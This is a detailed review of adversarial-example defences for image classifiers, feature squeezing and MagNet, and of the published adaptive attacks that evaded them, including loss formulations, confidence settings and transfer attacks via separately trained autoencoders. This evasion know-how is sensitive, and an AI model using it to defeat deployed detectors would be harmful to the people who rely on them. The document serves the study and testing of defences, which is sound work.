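The version of the detector that He and colleagues attacked combined rounding with a 2×2 median filter. They ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and gave their gradients equal weight. The rounded version again contributed no gradient, and they used it only to calculate the detector's score. They kept an image only if its score was below 0.3076, the MNIST threshold from an early version of Xu and colleagues' paper.

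On MNIST, evading the detector took perturbations 23% larger than defeating rounding alone. Their L2 size of 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.17 on a 0–1 scale, which a person would probably notice. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were equivalent to a change of about 3 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, which would probably go unnoticed. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images had an average detector score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so they appeared less suspicious by the detector's measure.

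Evading the joint detector on CIFAR-10 took smaller perturbations than defeating rounding alone. The detector should be harder to beat, because an adversarial image with a low score must nearly always fool the classifier after rounding as well. The difference probably comes from the search, which succeeded against rounding partly by luck. All these distances are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and a better search might find smaller ones.

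He and colleagues also combined three unrelated detectors that Carlini and Wagner had already broken one by one. Fooling all three on CIFAR-10 took an average perturbation of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier without detectors. The combination added so little partly because adversarial examples transferred between detectors. For one pair, 96% of the examples made against one detector alone also fooled the other, although the rate for other pairs was as low as 18%.

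### The reply: a lower threshold and a cap on the changes

Xu and colleagues responded in the published version of their paper by running the attack against their own MNIST classifier and final detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029. They also tested two targeted versions. The untargeted attack now succeeded on 68% of images. The targeted versions succeeded on 44% when the target was the next class and on 24% when it was the class with the lowest predicted probability. The attack took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

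They attributed the lower success rates to the different classifier and the much lower threshold. Suppose the classifier is almost certain of the wrong label before squeezing and only two classes have appreciable probability. A threshold of 0.3076 lets the probability of that label fall to about 85% after squeezing, whereas 0.0029 lets it fall only to about 99.85%. A lower threshold also tends to reject more clean inputs. Xu and colleagues had used 0.1147 in their earlier note, where the MNIST detector rejected 1.7% of clean digits. The final detector rejected 4.0%, though it also used a different classifier and an extra squeezer.

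Their main objection was that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. Without a limit, an attacker can turn one digit into another. When they capped the changes at an L∞ size of 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and to zero for both targeted ones. They seem to have clipped perturbations that were found without this cap, which is a weaker test than searching within it from the start.

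A better search might not succeed much more often on MNIST, however, because 1-bit rounding removes nearly all changes of up to 0.3. This protection comes from the black-and-white images and the choice of norm, so it is weak evidence about colour photographs. Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on MNIST because they had no suitable implementation of non-local means for the other datasets. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes a rival detector, also points out this gap.

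### A random cutoff

Xu and colleagues also proposed drawing the squeezer's settings at random for each image, because the attacker has to know exactly what the squeezer will do. In their experiment, they drew the cutoff between black and white from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625. They then tested an attacker who searched for images that would succeed at all three cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows success rates in per cent.

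| Cutoff and attack | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68 | 44 | 24 |
| Fixed cutoff, changes capped at 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random cutoff, same attack, no cap | 17.0 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs, no cap | 46.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 |

Randomizing the cutoff weakens the first attack because a pixel raised to 0.53 turns white at a cutoff of 0.5 but stays black at 0.55. The second attack can avoid this by raising the pixel above 0.6, which exceeds about 95% of the cutoffs the defender will draw. It regained much of the lost effectiveness, and for the least likely class it did slightly better than the original attack did against a fixed cutoff.

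To succeed, the attack needed larger perturbations, whose average L2 size rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted examples and from 4.67 to 5.76 for least-likely ones. Xu and colleagues describe many of the resulting images as unrecognisable or suspicious. However, three cutoffs are a crude sample of the distribution, and an attacker could average over many more.

### Confident examples

Sharma and Chen took a simpler approach in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They made attacks on the classifier stronger, without adding a loss term for evading the detector. They kept Xu and colleagues' classifiers, squeezers and thresholds, and drew 100 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

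The attacks relied mainly on κ, the lead in logits that the wrong class must reach in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Squeezing usually reduces this lead, but the detector compares probabilities, and softmax turns all large leads into probabilities close to 1. With two classes, a lead of 10 gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99995, and a lead of 40 gives it practically 1. On MNIST, the detector's score stays below 0.0029 as long as the lead after squeezing is at least about 6.5. An example made with κ = 10 can therefore lose about 3.5 of its lead and stay below that score, while one made with κ = 40 can lose more than 33.

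The CIFAR-10 detector is far more tolerant. With its threshold of 1.1402, an example can lose its whole lead and still pass.

Sharma and Chen compared Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with the elastic-net attack, EAD, which adds an L1 penalty. In the notation used for the Carlini-Wagner attack, EAD minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + c · ℓ(x′)

EAD adds an L1 penalty, weighted by β, to the squared L2 penalty of the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the two attacks are the same when β = 0. In the experiments, β was 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The squared L2 term barely penalises very small changes, while the L1 term penalises them in proportion to their size, so EAD leaves more pixels unchanged and changes the others by more.

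These are the results for untargeted attacks. "Success" means that the image fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

| Dataset | κ | CW success | CW L2 | CW L∞ | EAD success | EAD L2 | EAD L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 | 80% | 2.77 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
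| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 | 97% | 3.80 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 46% | 0.38 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.073 | 78% | 0.88 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.130 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.243 | 100% | 2.67 | 0.317 |

The distortions are averages, apparently over all examples that fooled the classifier, since the row with no successes against the detector has them too.

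Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10, but only with targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. Sharma and Chen's targeted attacks also failed completely at κ = 10, but the untargeted version of the same attack got 32% of CIFAR-10 images past the detector. Targeted attacks succeeded more often at higher κ, reaching 94% to 98% of CIFAR-10 images at κ = 50.

On MNIST, EAD was clearly the better attack, probably because it concentrates its changes, which pushes more pixels past the rounding cutoff. On CIFAR-10, the plain Carlini-Wagner attack did slightly better at κ = 50, which contradicts Sharma and Chen's claim that EAD did better in all cases.

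Sharma and Chen also raised ε for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, an ε of about 0.07 was enough for every untargeted example to succeed, compared with the 0.008 Xu and colleagues used. On MNIST, an ε of 0.9 was needed, and Sharma and Chen concede that those images are clearly distorted.

### How large a change counts as small

Every average L∞ distortion in the MNIST rows is well above the cap of 0.3, so Sharma and Chen's results do not contradict Xu and colleagues' success rate of at most 1% under the cap.

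Sharma and Chen
 and Xu and colleagues describe distortions of similar average size differently. Sharma and Chen say EAD's examples have minimal visual distortion, and their examples at κ = 20 have an average L2 size of 2.77. The successful untargeted examples in Xu and colleagues' adaptive test have an average L2 size of 2.80, but they say the adaptive attack often makes images that are unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. Both groups base their descriptions on sample images.

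This defence looks stronger when perturbations are measured in the L∞ norm than in L2. In L2, the squeezers on MNIST made an attacker use perturbations roughly two to three and a half times the size needed against the undefended classifier, which is a real but modest gain. Sharma and Chen's attacks also undermine the explanation that the detector held up because of its low threshold. They faced the same threshold of 0.0029, and with κ = 40 nearly all of their EAD examples evaded detection.

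The case for the defence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.031 on a 0–1 scale. The attacks that always succeeded exceeded this budget, but the iterative attack did so by little more than a factor of two, and Sharma and Chen found its images hard to tell from the originals.

### Later tests on colour images

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, ran a stronger adaptive attack on all three squeezers as a baseline for their own detector. Their targeted attack minimised

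L(x′, t) + Σᵢ ‖g(x′) − g(sᵢ(x′))‖₁

where t is the target class, g gives the classifier's probabilities, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the squeezers. The first term makes the classifier choose the target, and the second reduces the quantities from which the detector calculates its score. Unlike He and colleagues, they let rounding guide the search, using BPDA to supply the missing derivative.

The test used 1,000 images from each dataset. When attackers ignored the detector, it had caught 73.7% of adversarial examples on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 10%. Against the adaptive attack, at the same false positive rate, it caught at most 0.2% on ImageNet and 2.1% on CIFAR-10, so a clean image was more likely to be flagged than an adversarial one. Even when the detector rejected 20% of clean images, it caught less than 10% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and almost none on ImageNet.

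This test used an L∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are often visible. But their static tests at 0.03 give an upper bound on the detector's performance at the usual budget, because an adaptive attacker can always use a static attack. On ImageNet, with a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 66.9% of PGD examples but only 30.4% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's loss. An informed attacker with that budget could therefore get at least about 70% of such examples past it. On CIFAR-10, *KoALA* (2025), which also proposes its own detector, reports low detection of FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale.

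Newer detectors face the same difficulty at the usual budget. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers instead of comparing squeezed images. Used alone against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector, it achieved a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% at a budget of 8, with a false positive rate of 5%.

Attacks can evade feature squeezing by making the classifier uncertain, as well as by making it highly confident. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) generated attacks with several loss functions, none of which took the detector into account. One of them, based on Gini impurity, is largest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so maximising it moves images towards the decision boundary. The classifier has little confidence there, so squeezing cannot change its probabilities by much.

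Granese and colleagues measured the share of clean images that feature squeezing would have to reject to catch 95% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited in L2, this was 31% for attacks using the ordinary loss and 67% for attacks using the Gini loss. They also used a stricter count, in which an image was detected only if the detector caught every successful attack on it. Feature squeezing would then have to reject 74% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 71% on MNIST, averaged over the norms. The stricter count is appropriate when an attacker can make several versions of an image and submit whichever gets through.

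### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2, though the classifier is slow. This limits the advantage of detection over classification, which many researchers had pursued because rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than labelling it correctly.

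Here a "detector" means the whole system, which either rejects an input or gives it a label. It is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and if, for every input within distance ε of x, it either rejects the input or gives it the correct label. The new classifier handles an input z in two steps:

1. Run the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, output its label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

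Suppose the detector is robust on x and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. If the detector accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must find an input that the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of z. Any input w that the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts w, its label for w must be correct.

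The classifier's clean accuracy is therefore at least as high as the detector's, and the classifier is robust on every image where the detector is robust. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

A similar argument works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If it accepted a wrongly labelled input within ε of x, the point halfway between that input and x would also have the wrong label, which contradicts the classifier's robustness. This detector is robust at ε, but it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. Ignoring computing time, the option to reject therefore at most doubles the perturbation budget that a defence can withstand.

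Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this relation closely. Tramèr cites a classifier with a proven robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, and a detector with 37% at a budget of 8.

Tramèr then used the published results of 14 detectors to work out what classifier each would imply. Twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Feature squeezing, one of the detectors listed, had a reported robust accuracy of at least 67% on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 1.0, compared with 54% for the best classifier at a budget of 0.5.

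That comparison is less reliable than it looks. When a detector's error rates are reported separately, Tramèr subtracts the clean error, the missed attacks and the false positives from 100%. Xu and colleagues' clean accuracy of 69.7%, miss rate of 14.1% and false positive rate of 8.3% give about 47%, so the 67% must come from other inputs. Tramèr also treats success against a fixed set of attacks as a claim about all attacks, which Xu and colleagues did not make. They said that robustness to adaptive attackers needed further study.

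The theorem does not give a defender a usable classifier, because its second step requires searching every image within ε/2 of the input. For a neural network, no known method is guaranteed to complete that search in reasonable time. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that some task has a fast, robust detector but no fast, robust classifier.

Tramèr doubts that this loophole helps in practice. Human vision already suggests that robust classification is possible, so a slow robust classifier would not be surprising in itself. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and data seems to be scarcer than computation. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones, and nobody knows how to close that gap with more computation at prediction time. Tramèr admits that this evidence is not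 proof. A detector that appears to do better than the best classifiers do at half the perturbation budget may be a breakthrough, but more likely nobody has attacked it well enough yet.

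## MagNet: rebuilding inputs with autoencoders

Squeezers apply the same fixed rules to every image. MagNet, which Meng and Chen presented at the CCS security conference in 2017, instead uses filters trained on ordinary images. Its detectors reject images that differ too much from the training data, and its reformer rebuilds the rest before passing them to the classifier.

### Images near a surface

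An image of 28 by 28 pixels with random grey values looks like television static and almost never like a digit. The images that do look like digits occupy a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space of possible images, and they are connected. A 7, for example, remains a 7 as it is gradually thickened, tilted or moved to the left. A few such adjustments account for most of the variation among 7s, although each changes many pixels at once. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data in general lie on or near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

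A perturbation that follows the classifier's gradient need not stay on this surface. Meng and Chen therefore expect adversarial examples to lie off it, and they give two reasons why a classifier gets them wrong. Some images, such as a picture with no digit in it, are far from the surface, but the classifier must still pick a digit because it has no option to reject an input. Others are just off the surface, where there were no training examples and the classifier may generalise badly. The detectors are meant for the first kind and the reformer for the second.

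MagNet's definition of an adversarial example excludes any image that occurs naturally, so it partly assumes that attacks leave the surface, which the argument needs. The evidence for this is mixed. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that perturbations push images in directions that clean images rarely use, but it measured this in the internal representation of CLIP, a model that links images and text, whereas MagNet's autoencoders work on pixels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that leaving the surface cannot be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on it in 2019. MagNet should have trouble with these, since they would pass a detector and a reformer would have nothing to correct.

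### What an autoencoder can reveal

MagNet approximates the surface with autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a hidden representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation back into an image. Training adjusts both to make the output ae(x) as close as possible to the input x, on average over many clean images. If the hidden representation is smaller than the image, the network can't just copy its input and has to rely on regularities in the training data.

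A toy case adapted from *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows how this helps a defender. Suppose images have only two pixels, and the two are equal in every normal image. All normal images then lie on a diagonal line. An autoencoder can store the average of the two pixels and output it twice, which reproduces (0.6, 0.6) exactly. If an attacker changes that image to (0.7, 0.5), the autoencoder still outputs (0.6, 0.6). The defender can detect the attack from the distance of 0.14 between input and output, and the output is the original image.

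If the attacker in the same example moves the image along the line, to (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder reproduces the altered image perfectly, so the defence misses the change. It would also perfectly reproduce (100, 100), which is nothing like the training data. Bouman and Heskes prove that for every fully trained linear autoencoder, some inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data have a reconstruction error of zero.

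They also found it in a nonlinear autoencoder trained on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a point away from the representations of the training digits and got an image that resembled none of the three. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal training image was 8.47. Whether this happened in a given run depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. A defender with only clean data cannot reliably tell whether a trained autoencoder has this problem. However, these images are obviously odd, unlike slightly altered digits, so the result is mainly evidence against using reconstruction error to reject inputs far from the surface.

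Meng and Chen's autoencoders hardly compress their inputs. On MNIST, the reformer represents 784 pixels with 588 numbers, and another autoencoder, used only for detection, has 2,352 numbers in its hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, the hidden layers are as large as the image. To stop the CIFAR-10 network from learning to copy its input, Meng and Chen added faint random noise to the training images and trained the network to remove it. The network has three layers of 3×3 filters, so each output pixel depends only on a 7×7 patch of the input. It can learn how neighbouring pixels usually relate but not what a truck looks like, so in practice it is closer to a learned smoothing filter than to a model of all natural images.

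### Two kinds of detector

MagNet's first kind of detector uses the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ

and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. Because the choice of norm affects which errors it notices, Meng and Chen used one detector with p = 1 and another with p = 2 on MNIST, and set each threshold so that the detector rejected at most 0.1% of 5,000 clean validation digits.

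MagNet uses no adversarial examples for training or for setting its thresholds. An earlier detector trained on adversarial examples worked poorly when the strength of the attack changed. It rejected many clean images when trained on faint perturbations, and missed faint perturbations when trained on strong ones.

Reconstruction error misses perturbations that the autoencoder reproduces almost exactly. The second kind of detector therefore compares the classifier's predictions for the image and for its rebuilt version, much as feature squeezing does. If P and Q are the two lists of class probabilities, the score is their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

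JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M)

where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P, M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ · ln(Pᵢ / Mᵢ)

The score is 0 when the two predictions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no class has a nonzero probability in both.

Confident predictions cause a problem. Suppose there are two classes and an adversarial image gives the wrong one a lead of 20 in logits, which rebuilding cuts to 10. Half the lead has gone, but softmax turns both leads into probabilities above 0.9999, and the divergence is only about 0.000016. Meng and Chen solve this by dividing all logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

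softmax(l)ᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

With T = 10 the leads become 2 and 1, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence rises to 0.018, more than a thousand times its previous value. The temperature doesn't affect which class is most probable. Feature squeezing has no such correction, which is one reason highly confident examples get past it.

In tests, a low temperature worked better on adversarial examples made with low confidence, and a high one on those made with high confidence. The CIFAR-10 version of MagNet therefore uses two of these detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40, and a third based on reconstruction error. The thresholds allow a false positive rate of 1% for each of the temperature detectors and 0.5% for the reconstruction error detector.

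### The reformer

If any detector flags an image, MagNet rejects it. Otherwise the reformer, also an autoencoder, rebuilds the image, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version. The classifier has no special training for this.

Meng and Chen considered adding random noise to the input, which might also disrupt a delicate perturbation. They preferred an autoencoder because noise disturbs clean and adversarial images equally, whereas a good reformer should barely alter clean images and pull adversarial images back towards clean ones. In their sample images, the attacker's perturbations had no visible pattern, but the differences that remained after rebuilding followed the shapes in the original pictures, so they probably came mostly from the autoencoder's own blurring.

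### Results against static attackers

Meng and Chen tested MagNet with untargeted attacks on the undefended classifier. On MNIST, MagNet made the right decision on at least 99.2% of adversarial examples for nine of the ten attacks, and on 92.0% for the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%. But some of these attacks were very weak. They ran the fast gradient sign method with budgets of 0.005 and 0.01, where 0.3 is usual for MNIST, and the undefended classifier still labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of the images correctly.

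The CIFAR-10 attacks were more demanding. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with budgets on the 0–1 scale.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Budget | Without MagNet | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.025 | 46.0 | 99.9 |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.05 | 40.5 | 100.0 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.01 | 28.6 | 96.0 |
| Iterative, L∞ | 0.025 | 11.1 | 99.9 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.25 | 18.4 | 76.3 |
| Iterative, L2 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 83.3 |
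| DeepFool, L∞ | – | 4.5 | 93.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | – | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | – | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | – | 0.0 | 77.5 |

Clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, so the error rate rose by about two fifths. MagNet scores higher on many adversarial images than on clean ones because rejecting an image counts as correct only if the image is adversarial.

In each pair of rows that differ only in budget, MagNet did better against the larger one. Larger perturbations are harder for an autoencoder to reproduce and so easier to detect. This is clearer in the tests that vary κ, the confidence parameter of the Carlini-Wagner attack. At low κ an adversarial image stays close to the original, and the reformer usually restores the right label. At high κ the reformer fails, but the perturbation is large enough for the detectors to catch. In between, the image has changed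 too much for the reformer to correct but too little for the detectors to catch, so MagNet's accuracy dips. Meng and Chen call this a window of opportunity for the attacker. On CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed above 80% even in the dip, and on MNIST there was no visible dip.

### Comparison with feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues compared MagNet's detectors with their own on the same classifiers and adversarial examples. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted feature squeezing to match the false positive rates they had measured for MagNet.

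| Dataset | False positive rate | Examples counted | MagNet detected | Feature squeezing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | All | 91.77% | 69.08% |
| MNIST | 0.40% | Successful only | 95.61% | 78.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | All | 50.36% | 60.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | Successful only | 50.46% | 61.88% |

MagNet was clearly better on digits and worse on colour photographs. If one input in 1,000 were a successful attack, about 19% of its alarms on MNIST and about 4% on CIFAR-10 would be real, much as for feature squeezing. The comparison is approximate because the MNIST test included at most 1,000 clean digits, so a false-alarm rate of 0.40% means at most four false alarms.

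The detection rate of 50% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with Meng and Chen's figures of 76% to 100%, because Xu and colleagues tested only the detectors, whereas Meng and Chen also counted examples that the reformer repaired as successes. Xu and colleagues add that MagNet takes more work to set up, because it requires training an autoencoder on a whole dataset, and that an attacker can compute gradients through the entire system.

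### Eight autoencoders and a random choice

Meng and Chen conceded that white-box attacks on MagNet succeed, and hoped instead to make the defence unpredictable to a grey-box attacker. A defender could train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or even each image, so that the choice would act as a cipher's secret key does.

This only helps if the autoencoders differ enough, because otherwise an example made for one will fool the others. Meng and Chen therefore trained a group of n autoencoders together, with a loss that rewards disagreement:

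L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), average of all aeⱼ(x))

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term makes each autoencoder reproduce the image, and the second pushes each output away from the group's average. A larger α produces more variety but worse reconstructions. Eight autoencoders with identical designs were trained for three passes through the data with the ordinary loss, then for ten with this one, using α = 0.2.

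Meng and Chen made Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples against each of the eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10. When MagNet used the autoencoder the attack had targeted, accuracy was between 0% and 0.1%. When it used any of the others, accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1%. When it picked an autoencoder at random, accuracy was between 80% and 82%.

The last figure follows from the other two. An attacker who picks one of eight autoencoders guesses wrong seven times out of eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is about 81%. The result therefore depends on the attacker targeting only one autoencoder. Meng and Chen realised that a better attacker would try to fool all eight at once, but they did not run that attack.

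Their test also favoured the defence in another way. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack could not handle detectors and a reformer together, so they removed the detectors. They then thought it unfair to use high-confidence examples, which the detectors would normally catch, so they set the confidence parameter κ to 0. Examples made with this setting have almost no margin and are therefore among the least likely to fool a different model.

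### The attacker trains its own copies

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran the missing attack within a few months. They gave the defender 16 autoencoders and trained 32 different ones for the attacker. The attacker never saw the defender's autoencoders. It searched for an image that would defeat all of its own copies, detectors included, by minimising

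‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ_C(x′) + d · ℓ_D(x′)

ℓ_C(x′) = Σⱼ max( [largest Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ with i ≠ t] − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ )

ℓ_D(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Here Rⱼ is the attacker's j-th reformer, Dⱼ(x′) is the score from the attacker's j-th detector, and τⱼ is that detector's threshold. The first two terms come from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, with the loss summed over all the reformers. The third term, weighted by d, is zero when every detector accepts the image. The attack finds both c and d by trial.

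Carlini and Wagner gave their adversarial examples a margin of safety in two ways. They set κ to 1, so the target class had to score clearly higher than any other. They also made the attacker's detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. An image that passed the stricter detectors would probably pass the defender's too.

They attacked the first 1,000 test images in each dataset, with randomly chosen target classes.

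| Dataset | Success without MagNet | Success with MagNet | Average L2 without MagNet | Average L2 with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet increased the perturbation the attacker needed by 37% on MNIST and by 50% on CIFAR-10. An L2 distance of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale, which would be very hard to see. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, the value of κ or the thresholds, and expected that tuning them would make the perturbations smaller still. In the same paper, they also broke APE-GAN, a similar filter based on a generative model.

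The attack contradicted Meng and Chen because it stayed within their grey-box model, in which the attacker has only the classifier and the recipe for training the defence. They had already conceded that white-box attacks work. Their argument depended on adversarial examples made for one autoencoder rarely fooling another. That was true of examples made for a single autoencoder, but examples made for 32 almost always fooled one that the attacker had never seen.

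The comparison with a cipher fails because networks that learn the same task from the same data have much in common, and an attacker can find out what they share by training some. Breaking one key of a good cipher doesn't help with the next. Carlini and Wagner do not mention using the loss that rewards disagreement, so the defender's autoencoders may have been more alike than Meng and Chen intended. Training them to differ more would make their reconstructions worse, though, and wouldn't necessarily make their weaknesses differ. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security should test it with examples made on a separately trained copy of the defence, not just with examples from the undefended classifier.

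### Getting past MagNet without knowing about it

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* soon showed that MagNet was also vulnerable to static attackers. Lu, Chen and colleagues used the elastic-net attack EAD against the undefended classifier alone, then passed the resulting examples to MagNet. About 90% got through on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 10% and 52% for the ordinary L2 version of Carlini-Wagner.

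The most successful examples on both datasets had κ between 15 and 20, the medium range where the reformer no longer works and the detectors don't yet respond. Meng and Chen had seen no dip on MNIST, but Lu and colleagues found one at κ between 10 and 20. They suggest that EAD transfers better because its L1 penalty leaves the least important pixels unchanged.

They also tried to strengthen MagNet. One change added the two Jensen-Shannon detectors to the MNIST version, which had lacked them, and another increased the number of filters in each autoencoder layer from 3 to 256. The table shows the highest success rate that EAD achieved at any setting.

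| Dataset | Version of MagNet | Clean accuracy | EAD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original design | 99.13% | 90.2% |
| MNIST | With Jensen-Shannon detectors | 97.75% | 55.6% |
| MNIST | With 256 filters | 99.24% | 94.3% |
| MNIST | With both | 97.55% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original design | 83.33% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | With 256 filters | 83.40% | 93.7% |

The extra detectors helped considerably but lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 1.4 percentage points. Larger autoencoders strengthened the defence against Carlini-Wagner but weakened it against EAD, perhaps because an autoencoder that reproduces details more faithfully also reproduces the attacker's changes. Training the autoencoders to minimise L1 instead of L2 error didn't help against EAD either.

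These numbers warrant caution. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Meng and Chen's results and used a MagNet they trained themselves, with a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 86.9% of clean images instead of 90.6%. Their copy stopped only 48% of Carlini-Wagner examples at its weakest point, where Meng and Chen had reported more than 80%. Lu and colleagues also chose the best attack settings after seeing how MagNet responded. An attacker unaware of the defence could not do this, but might find those settings by chance after submitting several versions of an image. The size of the perturbations is also unclear. For the strongest MNIST attack, they report an average L1 distance of 0.43 and an average L2 distance of 2.80, but a perturbation's L1 norm can never be smaller than its L2 norm.

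### Autoencoder defences in 2025 and 2026

Breaking MagNet no longer requires an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on large language models the code of 51 published defence implementations and asked them to write attacks. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut accuracy to less than half its original level on only 11 of the 51. One of those 11 was a version of MagNet, and five of the six agents tested reduced its accuracy from 71.1% to between 0.1% and 0.4%. An attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

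The agents often got stuck when a defence had no usable gradient. MagNet has one throughout, which probably explains why the agents defeated it so easily. This was a white-box test with the usual L∞ budgets, so it adds little to what Meng and Chen had conceded, except to show how easy the attack has become. Carlini and colleagues warn that success in their benchmark does not definitively break a defence, because some of the implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. MagNet's low starting accuracy of 71.1% suggests that its implementation may be one of these.

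Researchers have since also used reconstruction error to detect AI-generated images. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, which tends to rebuild the generator's own images more accurately than real photographs, so an image with a low error is more likely to be fake. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, used projected gradient descent to raise the error of generated images until detectors classified them as real. One version of the attack pushes the image's hidden representation away from the original, and the other directly increases the visible difference between the image and its reconstruction.

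With L∞ budgets of 1 to 10 on the 0–255 scale, both versions substantially weakened all three detectors tested. The attacker didn't need to know which detector was in use, and the examples also worked on autoencoders they weren't made for. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) also finds reason to doubt the security of such detectors. These results don't carry over directly to MagNet, because an attacker there has to keep the reconstruction error low instead of raising it. But they confirm that reconstruction error responds to small, deliberate changes, and that attacks on it transfer between autoencoders, as Carlini and Wagner had found.

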